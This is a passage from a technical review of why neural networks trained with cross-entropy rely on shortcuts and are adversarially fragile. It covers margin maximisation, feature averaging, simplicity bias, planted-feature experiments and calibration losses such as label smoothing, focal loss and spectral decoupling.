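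A corollary intended for points that are near a subspace but not on it does not hold as stated. For the one-dimensional points 11 and 9, it gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the distance to the decision boundary, but the learned boundary is at 10, a distance of 1 from each point. The proof squares an inequality without checking the signs of its two sides.

Even the best possible margin in the last layer may not help. Nar and colleagues tried a loss that applies cross-entropy to differences between examples of opposite classes:

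$$\sum_{i,j} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-w^\top(\phi(x_i) - \phi(y_j))}\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is the output of the second-to-last layer, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are positive and negative examples. For a linear classifier, they prove that this loss leads to the best boundary, provided that one sets the bias afterwards. In the two-point example the only difference is (0, 2), so training never changes the first weight. With a neural network, however, minimising this loss failed to produce a large margin in the input. They suggest that the earlier layers still amplified small changes. A squared-error loss on the same differences worked better in their experiments.

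They also write that the problem of poor margins is "in fact not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss". When the features span few dimensions, any loss leaves some directions of the weights unpenalised, and training can move the weights along them. The two-point example supports this. Suppose a linear classifier minimises squared error with targets of 1 and −1. Vardi explains that training with very small steps leads to the zero-loss solution closest to the starting weights. If training starts from zero, that solution is again the weights (−5, 1) with a bias of −5, so squared error puts the boundary in the same place.

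### A small network that finds the best boundary

Margin maximisation in parameter space can also lead to the best boundary. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons, trained with the exponential loss on two inputs, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that both predictions are right, gradient descent moves the boundary towards the best position, 0, which is midway between the inputs.

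It gets there slowly. If neuron $i$ has weight $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the boundary eventually lies at

$$x^\star = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the boundary's distance from 0, its best position, therefore shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ for almost every starting point, a rate they call prohibitively slow. But the inputs can be far from the boundary long before it converges. If the constant were 1, the boundary would be about 0.14 from 0 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.07 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the nearer input would be 0.86 from the boundary, compared with a best possible distance of 1.

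### When small weights and large distances conflict

With more neurons, the solution with smaller weights can be much less robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. Input $\mathbf{x}_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere, and half of the inputs belong to each class. The score is the sum of the outputs of the positive neurons minus that of the negative neurons. They compare two networks with one neuron per training input:

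$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\tfrac{2}{d}\mathbf{x}_j^\top\mathbf{x} - 1\Bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{x}_j^\top\mathbf{x}\Bigr)$$

A third network could merge all the neurons of a class into one by adding their weights. All three networks give every training input an output margin of exactly 1. The table compares them for $d = 3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

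| Network | Squared length of all weights and biases | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, with biases | 6,148 | at least 27.7 |
| One neuron per input, no biases | 3,073 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 3 | 1.00 |

In the first network, the biases switch off every neuron except the one for the current input, so small changes in the other 3,071 coordinates have no effect. In the second, the other neurons are close to switching on, so an attacker can activate all the neurons of the opposite class at once by slightly changing many coordinates. The robust network has the longest parameter vector, so margin maximisation favours the other two.

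Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For such inputs, there is a robust network whose prediction on any training example changes only if the example is moved a distance of order $\sqrt d$, which is about the distance to an example of the other class. Two-layer ReLU networks trained to a low enough loss satisfy the KKT conditions for margin maximisation in the limit. In every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies these conditions, a change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to flip the prediction, where $m$ is the number of training examples, provided each class makes up a fixed share of them.

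The change is the same for every example, apart from its sign, and points along $\sum_i y_i\mathbf{x}_i$, the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. Under the theorem's conditions, each training example has an output margin of exactly 1. Subtracting a suitable multiple of this vector from a positive example does not increase the output of any positive neuron, and it increases the total amount the negative neurons subtract by at least 2. The network's output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or lower. The result does not depend on the number of neurons or on the initial weights.

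The proof requires the number of training examples, $m$, to be small relative to the input dimension, $d$. Even if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, $m$ can be at most $(d+1)/3$, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-sized inputs, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Vardi and colleagues exceeded this limit in experiments with random inputs and random labels, using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. The researchers trained to a loss below $10^{-30}$, which required repeatedly increasing the step size. At least 92% of the examples had output margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the predicted class of all of those.

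### Clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to new examples and larger training sets. Their data form $k$ Gaussian clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. They prove that a network satisfying the KKT conditions classifies almost every new example correctly. However, if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips that network's prediction on almost every new example. They also construct an equally accurate network, with one neuron per cluster, for which a perturbation must be larger than $\sqrt d/8$ to change its prediction.

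The noise within a cluster can have a length of about $\sqrt d$. The trained network tolerates random changes of that size but fails on a deliberate change that is shorter by a factor of order $\sqrt k$. Other classifiers can avoid this weakness on the same data. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, simply giving each input the label of the nearest training example is accurate and withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$.

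At a realistic input dimension of $d = 3{,}072$, with noise of length $\sqrt d$, no number of clusters satisfies the theorem's conditions. If the noise length is only about 1 and the centres are exactly perpendicular, the theorem allows at most nine clusters. The theorem also does not specify the constant in front of $\sqrt{d/k}$, so it describes how vulnerability grows with the number of clusters but does not give a value for a particular network.

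### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions do not say what each neuron has learned. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, compare two classifiers for similar data, with $K$ perpendicular cluster centres $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ of length 1:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k\in\text{pos}}\boldsymbol\mu_k^\top\mathbf{x}\Bigr) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{k\in\text{neg}}\boldsymbol\mu_k^\top\mathbf{x}\Bigr)$$

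$$F^{(p)}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k\in\text{pos}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol\mu_k^\top\mathbf{x})^p - \sum_{k\in\text{neg}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol\mu_k^\top\mathbf{x})^p$$

The first blends all the centres of a class into one direction. The second, with $p$ at least 2, responds to each centre separately. Both are accurate on clean data when the clusters are tight.

Suppose there are six positive and four negative clusters. An attacker starts at a positive centre, subtracts 0.1 along each positive centre and adds 0.1 along each negative one, which moves the input a distance of 0.32. The score of $F$ falls from 1 to (1 − 0.6) − 0.4 = 0, which puts the input on the decision boundary. The score of $F^{(3)}$ falls only to 0.9³ − 4 × 0.1³ = 0.725. In general, Min and Vidal prove that a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt K$ can defeat $F$, while $F^{(p)}$ is robust to perturbations of length up to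 about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

They conjectured that ordinary ReLU networks learn $F$ when training starts from very small weights. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a closely related setting in which training changes only the first layer. After a finite number of training steps on two-class cross-entropy, every positive neuron's weight vector is close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative neurons. When the centres have length $\sqrt d$, an adversarial perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can change the trained network's prediction on almost every example, although a network exists that is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

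The theorem does not rely on the slow approach to a margin-maximising direction, but it assumes the number of dimensions is at least of order $k^{10}$. For ten clusters, that is 10 billion times an unspecified constant. Li and colleagues say their assumptions may be stronger than necessary. They also saw averaging in a much smaller experiment, in which they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a pretrained ResNet-18. The weights for each group were about equally aligned with all five of its classes.

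### The same loss can give a robust network

Whether neurons learn averages of the cluster centres depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal replaced ReLU with a polynomial version that multiplies a neuron's response by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. The average of six perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.41 with each of them. With $p = 3$, a neuron pointing along this average therefore loses five sixths of its response to each centre, while a neuron pointing at one centre keeps its full response to that centre. In a simulation with ten clusters, networks with $p = 1$ learned the two averages, while those with $p = 3$ learned all ten centres and were much more robust.

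The change also helped on real images. When Min and Vidal used cross-entropy to train networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, larger values of $p$ gave more robust networks. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) later proved that training a two-layer network with a polynomial ReLU, without adversarial examples, finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres.

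More detailed labels can also prevent averaging. Li and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, again with cross-entropy, each neuron aligns with a single centre. Summing the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. A network that blends the centres can also fit the cluster labels with almost no loss, but gradient descent finds the robust solution when trained on these labels and the fragile one when trained on class labels.

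In line with this, Li and colleagues found that ResNet-18s trained on all ten CIFAR-10 or MNIST labels resisted attacks on the two-class task better than those trained on only two labels. The ten-label networks also received more information about each image, so less averaging may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Blended features and narrow features

Feature averaging is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they use too few features, since an averaging network uses the features of all $k$ clusters. Each example contains only its own cluster's feature, so a network that ignored that feature would have no basis for classifying the cluster's examples. Gradient starvation requires an example to contain a second feature that the network could have learned but did not, so these theorems cannot test it.

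The averaging network compresses $k$ features into two internal directions, one per class. Li and colleagues connect averaging with simplicity bias, and the averaging network's decision boundary is close to a single flat surface, which is simpler than the robust network's many-sided boundary. But near any one example, the robust network responds to only one feature, while the averaging network responds to all $k$, so an attacker can exploit $k$ directions at once.

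## Experiments with planted features

It is hard to tell which properties of a bird photograph a network uses, because nobody can list them all or change one without affecting the others. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, and that earlier researchers therefore used semi-synthetic data. These researchers plant features whose relation to the label they know, train a network, and then change one feature in the test data to see how much the predictions depend on it.

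### One axis or two

*Gradient Starvation* begins with an experiment of this kind in two dimensions. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points arranged in two moon shapes. No straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small margin of 0.1. With this change, the network separated the classes using only the horizontal axis.

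Spectral decoupling restored the curve and moved the boundary further from the data. Longer training did not restore the curve, nor did weight decay, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

A network with 500 hidden units can probably fit both arrangements without error. If so, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling in both as the logits grow. This pressure towards confidence therefore does not make a network ignore an axis unless one feature is also enough to classify the training data, as the horizontal axis was after the shift.

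### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, a network has to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, but in only 10% of the test images.

Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the two training sets and trained a small fully connected network on them, with and without spectral decoupling. They compared the results with those of invariant risk minimisation, which needs the sets kept separate because it is designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

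| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Plain cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers removed the digits from the test images and left only the colour. The plain network and the one with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The plain network's predictions had an entropy of 0.00, meaning complete certainty, while the other network's had an entropy of 0.41. (With natural logarithms, an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69.) When the images contained both digits and reversed colours, the plain network scored 23.9% and the other 67.2%. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that the network with spectral decoupling still learned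 colour, but also learned shape, which could overrule colour.

This is the most direct evidence from planted features that confidence and feature use are linked. Lower confidence alone cannot explain the higher accuracy, because temperature scaling would also raise the plain network's entropy without changing its predictions. Spectral decoupling must therefore have changed how much shape affects the network's predictions relative to colour.

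The plain network's preference for colour was also reasonable given its training data. Colour matches about 85% of the pooled training labels, and shape matches 75%. If the two kinds of error are independent, colour gives odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of a label and shape 3 to 1. The best classifier for the training distribution therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, with a confidence of about 0.65. It would be 85% accurate on new images from that distribution and 10% accurate on the test images. A classifier can recognise shapes perfectly, be calibrated on data like its training data, and still do worse on this test than the plain network did. A classifier does well on this test only if it gives shape more weight than the training data justify.

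Pezeshki and colleagues found settings that did this by tuning the penalty's strength and starting step (450 of 2,000) on the test environment, where the colours were reversed. They acknowledge that this access to test data is not realistic, and present the result only as a probe of how much control spectral decoupling offers over feature use. They add that ordinary overfitting began at step 450, so it might be possible to choose the settings without the test data.

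The plain network reached 91.1% training accuracy. The best general rule could reach only 85%, so the network had also memorised some of the exceptions, as the linear classifier did in Puli and colleagues' simulation.

### Features that predict equally well

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) planted features that each determined the label perfectly and differed only in simplicity. The simple feature has values from 0.1 to 1 for positive examples and from −1 to −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separates the classes. In a complex feature, the classes alternate along the axis in five or seven slabs, so a classifier needs four or six thresholds.

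To test how much the network relied on a feature, the researchers replaced its value in each test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset. They then measured how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

One dataset had one simple coordinate and 49 complex ones with five slabs each. Randomising the simple coordinate reduced the ranking score to 0.5. Randomising all 49 complex ones left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on data without the simple coordinate.

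Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the vehicles alone.

This tendency to use simple features even when complex ones predict as well or better is called simplicity bias. It persisted when the researchers added noise to the simple coordinate so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-slab coordinate still allowed 100%. The best networks from a search over training settings reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data and still ignored the slabs. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised many of the examples for which the simple feature predicted the wrong class.

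Shah and colleagues also connect simplicity bias with misplaced confidence. If the logits do not depend on the complex features, the network stays just as confident when all of those features contradict the simple one. Here narrow feature use causes the misplaced confidence, the reverse of the causal order in the argument against cross-entropy.

The same data show simply how using few features can make a classifier easier to attack. Suppose an attacker must move any one coordinate by 0.1 to change the evidence from it. Moving the input by 0.1 is then enough to defeat a classifier that uses one coordinate. If a classifier changed its answer only when all 50 coordinates had moved, the attacker would need to move the input by 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71. Shah and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would defeat a network on many inputs at once, and found that 99.6% of it fell on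 the simple coordinate.

Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to fool the network to the training data. It made networks more robust, partly because they combined several simple features, but they still ignored every complex feature and did not reach the best possible robustness.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) planted shortcuts in 2,914 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square whose position varied. They trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy and tested it on images in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes.

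Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the network detects. The table shows the gap in sensitivity, in percentage points, between images that follow the planted correlation and images that go against it.

| Strength of correlation in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 44.5 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| 85% | 74.5 | 73.5 | 42.3 |
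| 95% | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

A gap of 100 points means that the network detected every diseased patient whose image followed the correlation and none of the others.

To measure confidence inside the network, Boland and colleagues attached a small linear classifier to each of several intermediate layers after training. They defined its confidence as how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. With a perfectly correlated shortcut, the network was more confident than one trained on clean images. The extra confidence appeared in the earliest layers for noise, but mostly in later layers for the squares. The researchers suggest that noise consists of low-level features that need little processing, while a network needs several layers to detect a square.

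They call the network with the shortcut overconfident because it was more confident than the clean one. It was probably overconfident in the stricter sense too, because it would be right on only about half of the balanced test images if it followed the shortcut in both classes. The experiment changed the data but not the loss, so it shows that an easy shortcut raises confidence, but it cannot show that the pressure towards confidence made the network choose the shortcut. Training also stopped once the validation loss had not improved for 15 epochs, so reliance on the shortcut did not require thousands of epochs of growing logits.

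Boland and colleagues then trained a second network to match the layer-by-layer probabilities of a teacher, a network trained on a small set of images without the shortcut. They added this matching term to the cross-entropy loss. With a perfectly correlated shortcut, training with the teacher reduced the gap from 100 to 37.7 points for noise and to 7.9 for the fixed square. The teacher lowers confidence but also provides information about the disease. That information seems to matter, because they report that the teacher worked better than penalising confidence in the intermediate layers.

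### Architecture

Several researchers explain simplicity bias without referring to the loss. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute it largely to activation functions, the functions, such as ReLU, that each neuron applies to its input. They used collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of which predicted the collage's label, one of ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and when only the photograph predicted the label, its accuracy was no better than chance (10%).

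The researchers then replaced ReLU with a flexible curve defined by about 50 points. They adjusted the curve to give the best accuracy on validation images in which only one of the two tiles predicted the label, then trained new networks with it. With no other change to the network, one curve made the networks rely more on the photograph and another made them rely more on the digit. The loss alone therefore does not determine which feature a network uses.

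The network shifted only partly towards using the photographs. Its accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on photographs whose labels could not be inferred from a digit, and with enough training it returned to relying mainly on the digit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also reports lasting reliance on simple features. With handwritten digits as a shortcut, accuracy outside the training distribution did not rise late in training. The validation images in Teney and colleagues' experiment also indicated which tile the method should favour, much as the test environment did in Colored MNIST. Ordinary activation functions may not differ enough to change which features a network uses. Shah and colleagues tried several on their slab data, and the networks still used only the simple feature.

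In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the simplicity bias of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. They measured the bias as the ratio of the model's response to broad patterns in an image to its response to fine detail. A smoother activation function in one ResNet version raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Across their fine-tuning experiments, models with a stronger bias did better on images from outside the training distribution, while models with a weaker bias better resisted attacks aimed directly at them. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that simplicity bias makes networks fail in both ways. However, the study did not plant features, and broad patterns are not necessarily shortcuts.

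### The amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A description consists of a model $p$ and the corrections needed where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong. For $N$ examples, its expected length is

$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

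where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's own description. The second term is the cross-entropy loss on new data, multiplied by the number of examples.

Suppose colour matches the label in 75% of images and digit shape matches it in all of them. Encoding the labels takes 0.81 bits per image using colour and none using shape. If the model for shape needs 1,000 more bits to describe, the total description is shorter with colour up to about 1,230 images and shorter with shape beyond that. If colour matches the label in 90% of images, the labels take only 0.47 bits per image using colour, and shape gives the shorter description only after about 2,130 images.

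Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured digits and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. To estimate the length of each model, they trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the extra loss before the network had learned that feature, so features that a network learns quickly count as simple. They then varied the strength and complexity of the features and compared the predicted switch points with the switch points of networks trained on all the features together. The correlation was 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

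More data can also lead a network away from the stable feature. In another experiment, 15% of the labels did not match the digit, and a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image showed which of two colour codes applied. A network had to memorise 100 patterns to use this cue. Networks relied on the digit when trained on an intermediate amount of data, but switched to the more complex cue when trained on more.

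The theory explains why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored slabs that predicted no better than the simple feature, since a more complex model would save no bits at any sample size. The experiment with the noisy simple feature fits the theory less easily. The sample was large enough for networks to learn the slabs on their own, so the theory can account for this result only if networks switch to the slabs at an even larger sample size.

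All of this depends on how well each feature predicts the label and how quickly the network learns it. It does not require confidence to keep growing after the network has classified every training example correctly. But Marty and colleagues used cross-entropy in every run, both to train the networks and to estimate the lengths, so their results cannot show whether the switch would come at the same point with another loss.

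### The optimiser

Changing the optimiser can also change which feature a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained two-layer networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Zeros had a red 2 × 2 pixel patch in the corner, and the other digits had a green one. With the colours swapped at test time, networks trained with Adam relied more on the digit and were more accurate than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

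*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on handwritten digits with a planted pixel. It found that the better optimiser depends on the strength of the shortcut. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant feature and SGD mainly learned that. When the pixel was bright, SGD mainly learned the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned the digit alongside the pixel.

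By contrast, networks trained on Shah and colleagues' slab data ignored the complex features with every common optimiser the researchers tried. A different optimiser may help only when the stable feature is not much harder to learn than the shortcut.

### Planted features without cross-entropy

Researchers could isolate the effect of the loss by training the same network on the same planted features with cross-entropy, hinge loss and squared error. Neither Pezeshki and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report such a comparison. Pezeshki and colleagues mention evidence that networks trained with squared error are more robust, and conjecture that this is because gradient starvation affects them less. However, Lim and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained with squared error can also rely on a shortcut, which is a reason for caution.

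Shah and colleagues proved a result for the hinge loss, though they did not run this comparison. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs with $d$ coordinates. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a complex feature with three slabs, equal to 0 in negative examples and to +1 or −1 with equal probability in positive ones. The rest are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies almost every new example correctly, but its weights on the first coordinate are larger than those on the second by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. The weights on the second coordinate have hardly moved from their starting values.

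The network learns the complex feature slowly because the feature's average is zero in both classes. A neuron with almost no weight on it therefore gets almost no signal about whether to raise or lower that weight, while the first coordinate gives a steady signal in every example. In the proof, all the output margins stay below 1, so each example's hinge loss keeps its full gradient, and the slow learning does not come from the shrinking gradient seen with cross-entropy.

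A network can therefore ignore a perfectly predictive feature even when the loss does not reward margins above 1. Under cross-entropy, a margin of 1 would correspond to a confidence of only 0.73. The theorem does not rule out that cross-entropy makes the problem worse. Margin control succeeded in Puli and colleagues' simulation, which suggests that how a loss treats large margins can matter for some planted features.

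## Experiments that change the loss on real images and text

Almost all the experiments with planted features used cross-entropy, so they cannot show how much the loss matters. A more direct test is to lower a network's confidence and see whether it relies on a wider range of features. Researchers can lower confidence after training, by rescaling the logits, or during training, with a loss that discourages large output margins.

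### Temperature scaling as a test of cause

Guo and colleagues call temperature scaling the simplest and often the most effective remedy for miscalibration. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) report that a temperature of 1.9 reduced the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.1%.

Rescaling the logits after training changes a network's confidence but leaves its weights, features, predictions and decision boundary unchanged. High reported confidence itself therefore cannot cause a network to rely on shortcuts or fail under attack. The pressure towards high confidence during training might still be the cause, and testing that requires a different training loss.

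### How other losses limit the output margin

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the targets. With $K$ classes, it takes a share $\alpha$ of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[(1-\alpha)\,t_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\Bigr]\log p_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss on an example is lowest when the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.901 and every other class 0.001. The output margin is then 6.8, and a larger margin raises the loss.

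Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class $y$:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

This loss keeps decreasing until $p_y = 1$, so the margin still grows, but more slowly. With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient for an example whose correct class has probability 0.9 is about 260 times smaller than under cross-entropy. In the simple case where training changes the margin directly, the margin reaches only about 3.1 in the time it would take to reach 10 under cross-entropy.

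Squared loss, in the version that Hui and colleagues use, applies directly to the logits $z$:

$$L_{\text{square}} = \frac{1}{K}\Bigl[\kappa\,(z_y - M)^2 + \sum_{j\neq y} z_j^2\Bigr]$$

The loss is lowest when the correct logit equals $M$ and the others equal zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of the correct class, and the standard version has $\kappa = M = 1$.

The logit penalty adds the squared logits to cross-entropy:

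$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\log p_y + \beta\sum_k z_k^2$$

Spectral decoupling is the two-class form of this penalty, with a single score in place of the separate logits.

| Loss | Output margin at which the loss on one example is lowest | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Grows without limit |
| Label smoothing | $\log\bigl(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha\bigr)$ | 6.8 for 100 classes, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
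| Focal loss | None | Grows more slowly |
| Squared loss | $M$ | 1 in the standard version |
| Spectral decoupling | The $m$ that solves $1/(1+e^m) = \lambda m$ | 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$ |

Focal loss lowers confidence by shrinking the gradients of well-classified examples even faster than cross-entropy does. According to the theory of gradient starvation, this shrinkage is what leaves some features unlearned. If the theory is right, focal loss could improve calibration but make starvation worse.

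### Effects on calibration

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these losses on images and text. The table gives each loss's adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of examples, before and after temperature scaling. The Brier loss is squared error on the probabilities instead of the logits, so it has no finite best margin either.

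| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% → 3.4% | 6.5% → 3.6% | 7.8% → 4.0% | 5.1% → 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% → 2.1% | 1.7% → 1.2% | 3.9% → 2.9% | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.2% → 5.4% | 4.4% → 4.1% | 15.3% → 6.3% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (articles), convolutional network | 17.9% → 2.2% | 13.6% → 3.1% | 4.4% → 2.6% | 8.7% → 3.8% |
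| SST (film reviews), Tree-LSTM | 7.3% → 3.4% | 8.1% → 2.8% | 5.1% → 4.2% | 16.0% → 2.2% |

Before temperature scaling, models trained with focal loss were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy in every row except the last. After scaling, the differences were much smaller, and cross-entropy had the lowest error on the news articles.

Label smoothing and focal loss sometimes made networks underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing gave the same error as cross-entropy, but the best temperature was 0.7. For focal loss on the film reviews, the best temperature was 0.5. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence, so both networks were underconfident. Focal loss can cause this because its expected value is not lowest at the true probabilities. For the blurry photographs of which 80% show cats, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest when the network gives "cat" a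 probability of about 0.59.

Squared loss looks much worse by this measure. In the comparison by Hui and colleagues, it had a higher ECE than cross-entropy on 26 of 32 tasks. On MNIST, its ECE was 75.0% despite an accuracy of 97.7%. Most of that ECE comes from the softmax function, which gives the correct class a probability of only 0.23 when its logit is exactly 1 and the other nine are 0. With $M = 10$ on CIFAR-100, squared loss had an ECE of 12.7%, compared with 17.9% for cross-entropy.

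Converting the same outputs into probabilities in a different way gives good calibration. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the best score under squared loss is $2\eta - 1$, where $\eta$ is the true probability of +1. Adding 1 to this score and halving the result gives $\eta$. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss and weight decay approach the true probabilities as the data grow. The ECE of a network trained with squared loss depends heavily on the choice of conversion, so it is weak evidence about the network's features.

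Hui and colleagues also propose squentropy, which adds the average squared logit of the incorrect classes to cross-entropy. It does not limit the correct logit, yet it had the lowest ECE of the three losses on 26 of the 32 tasks. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell to 10.9% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.5%. A loss can therefore improve calibration without capping the output margin. The closest evidence on calibration for spectral decoupling is the Colored MNIST experiment, which measured entropy rather than ECE.

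A change of loss can lower a classifier's confidence without changing its decisions. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a logistic regression with two weights on 4,000 points from four Gaussian clusters, after flipping 10% of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ gave the same decision regions and the same relative weight to the two inputs, but the weights were much larger under cross-entropy. Misclassified points almost always had confidence above 90% under cross-entropy and much lower confidence under focal loss. A deep network has many more ways to fit its data, so changing the loss may also change the features it uses.

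### Margin control on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments

Puli and colleagues tested whether losses with a finite best margin reduce reliance on shortcuts. Let $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ be two-class cross-entropy at output margin $m$. Their four margin-control losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{σ-damp:}\quad & \ell\bigl(m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))\bigr) \\
\text{σ-stitch:}\quad & \ell(m)\ \text{if}\ m\le u,\qquad \ell(2u-m)\ \text{if}\ m>u \\
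\text{marg-log:}\quad & \ell(m) + \lambda\log(1+m^2) \\
\text{spectral decoupling:}\quad & \ell(m) + \lambda m^2
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the first loss, the damped margin inside $\ell$ peaks at $0.278T$, when the actual margin is about $1.28T$. Any further increase in the margin raises the loss. In the second, the best margin is $u$.

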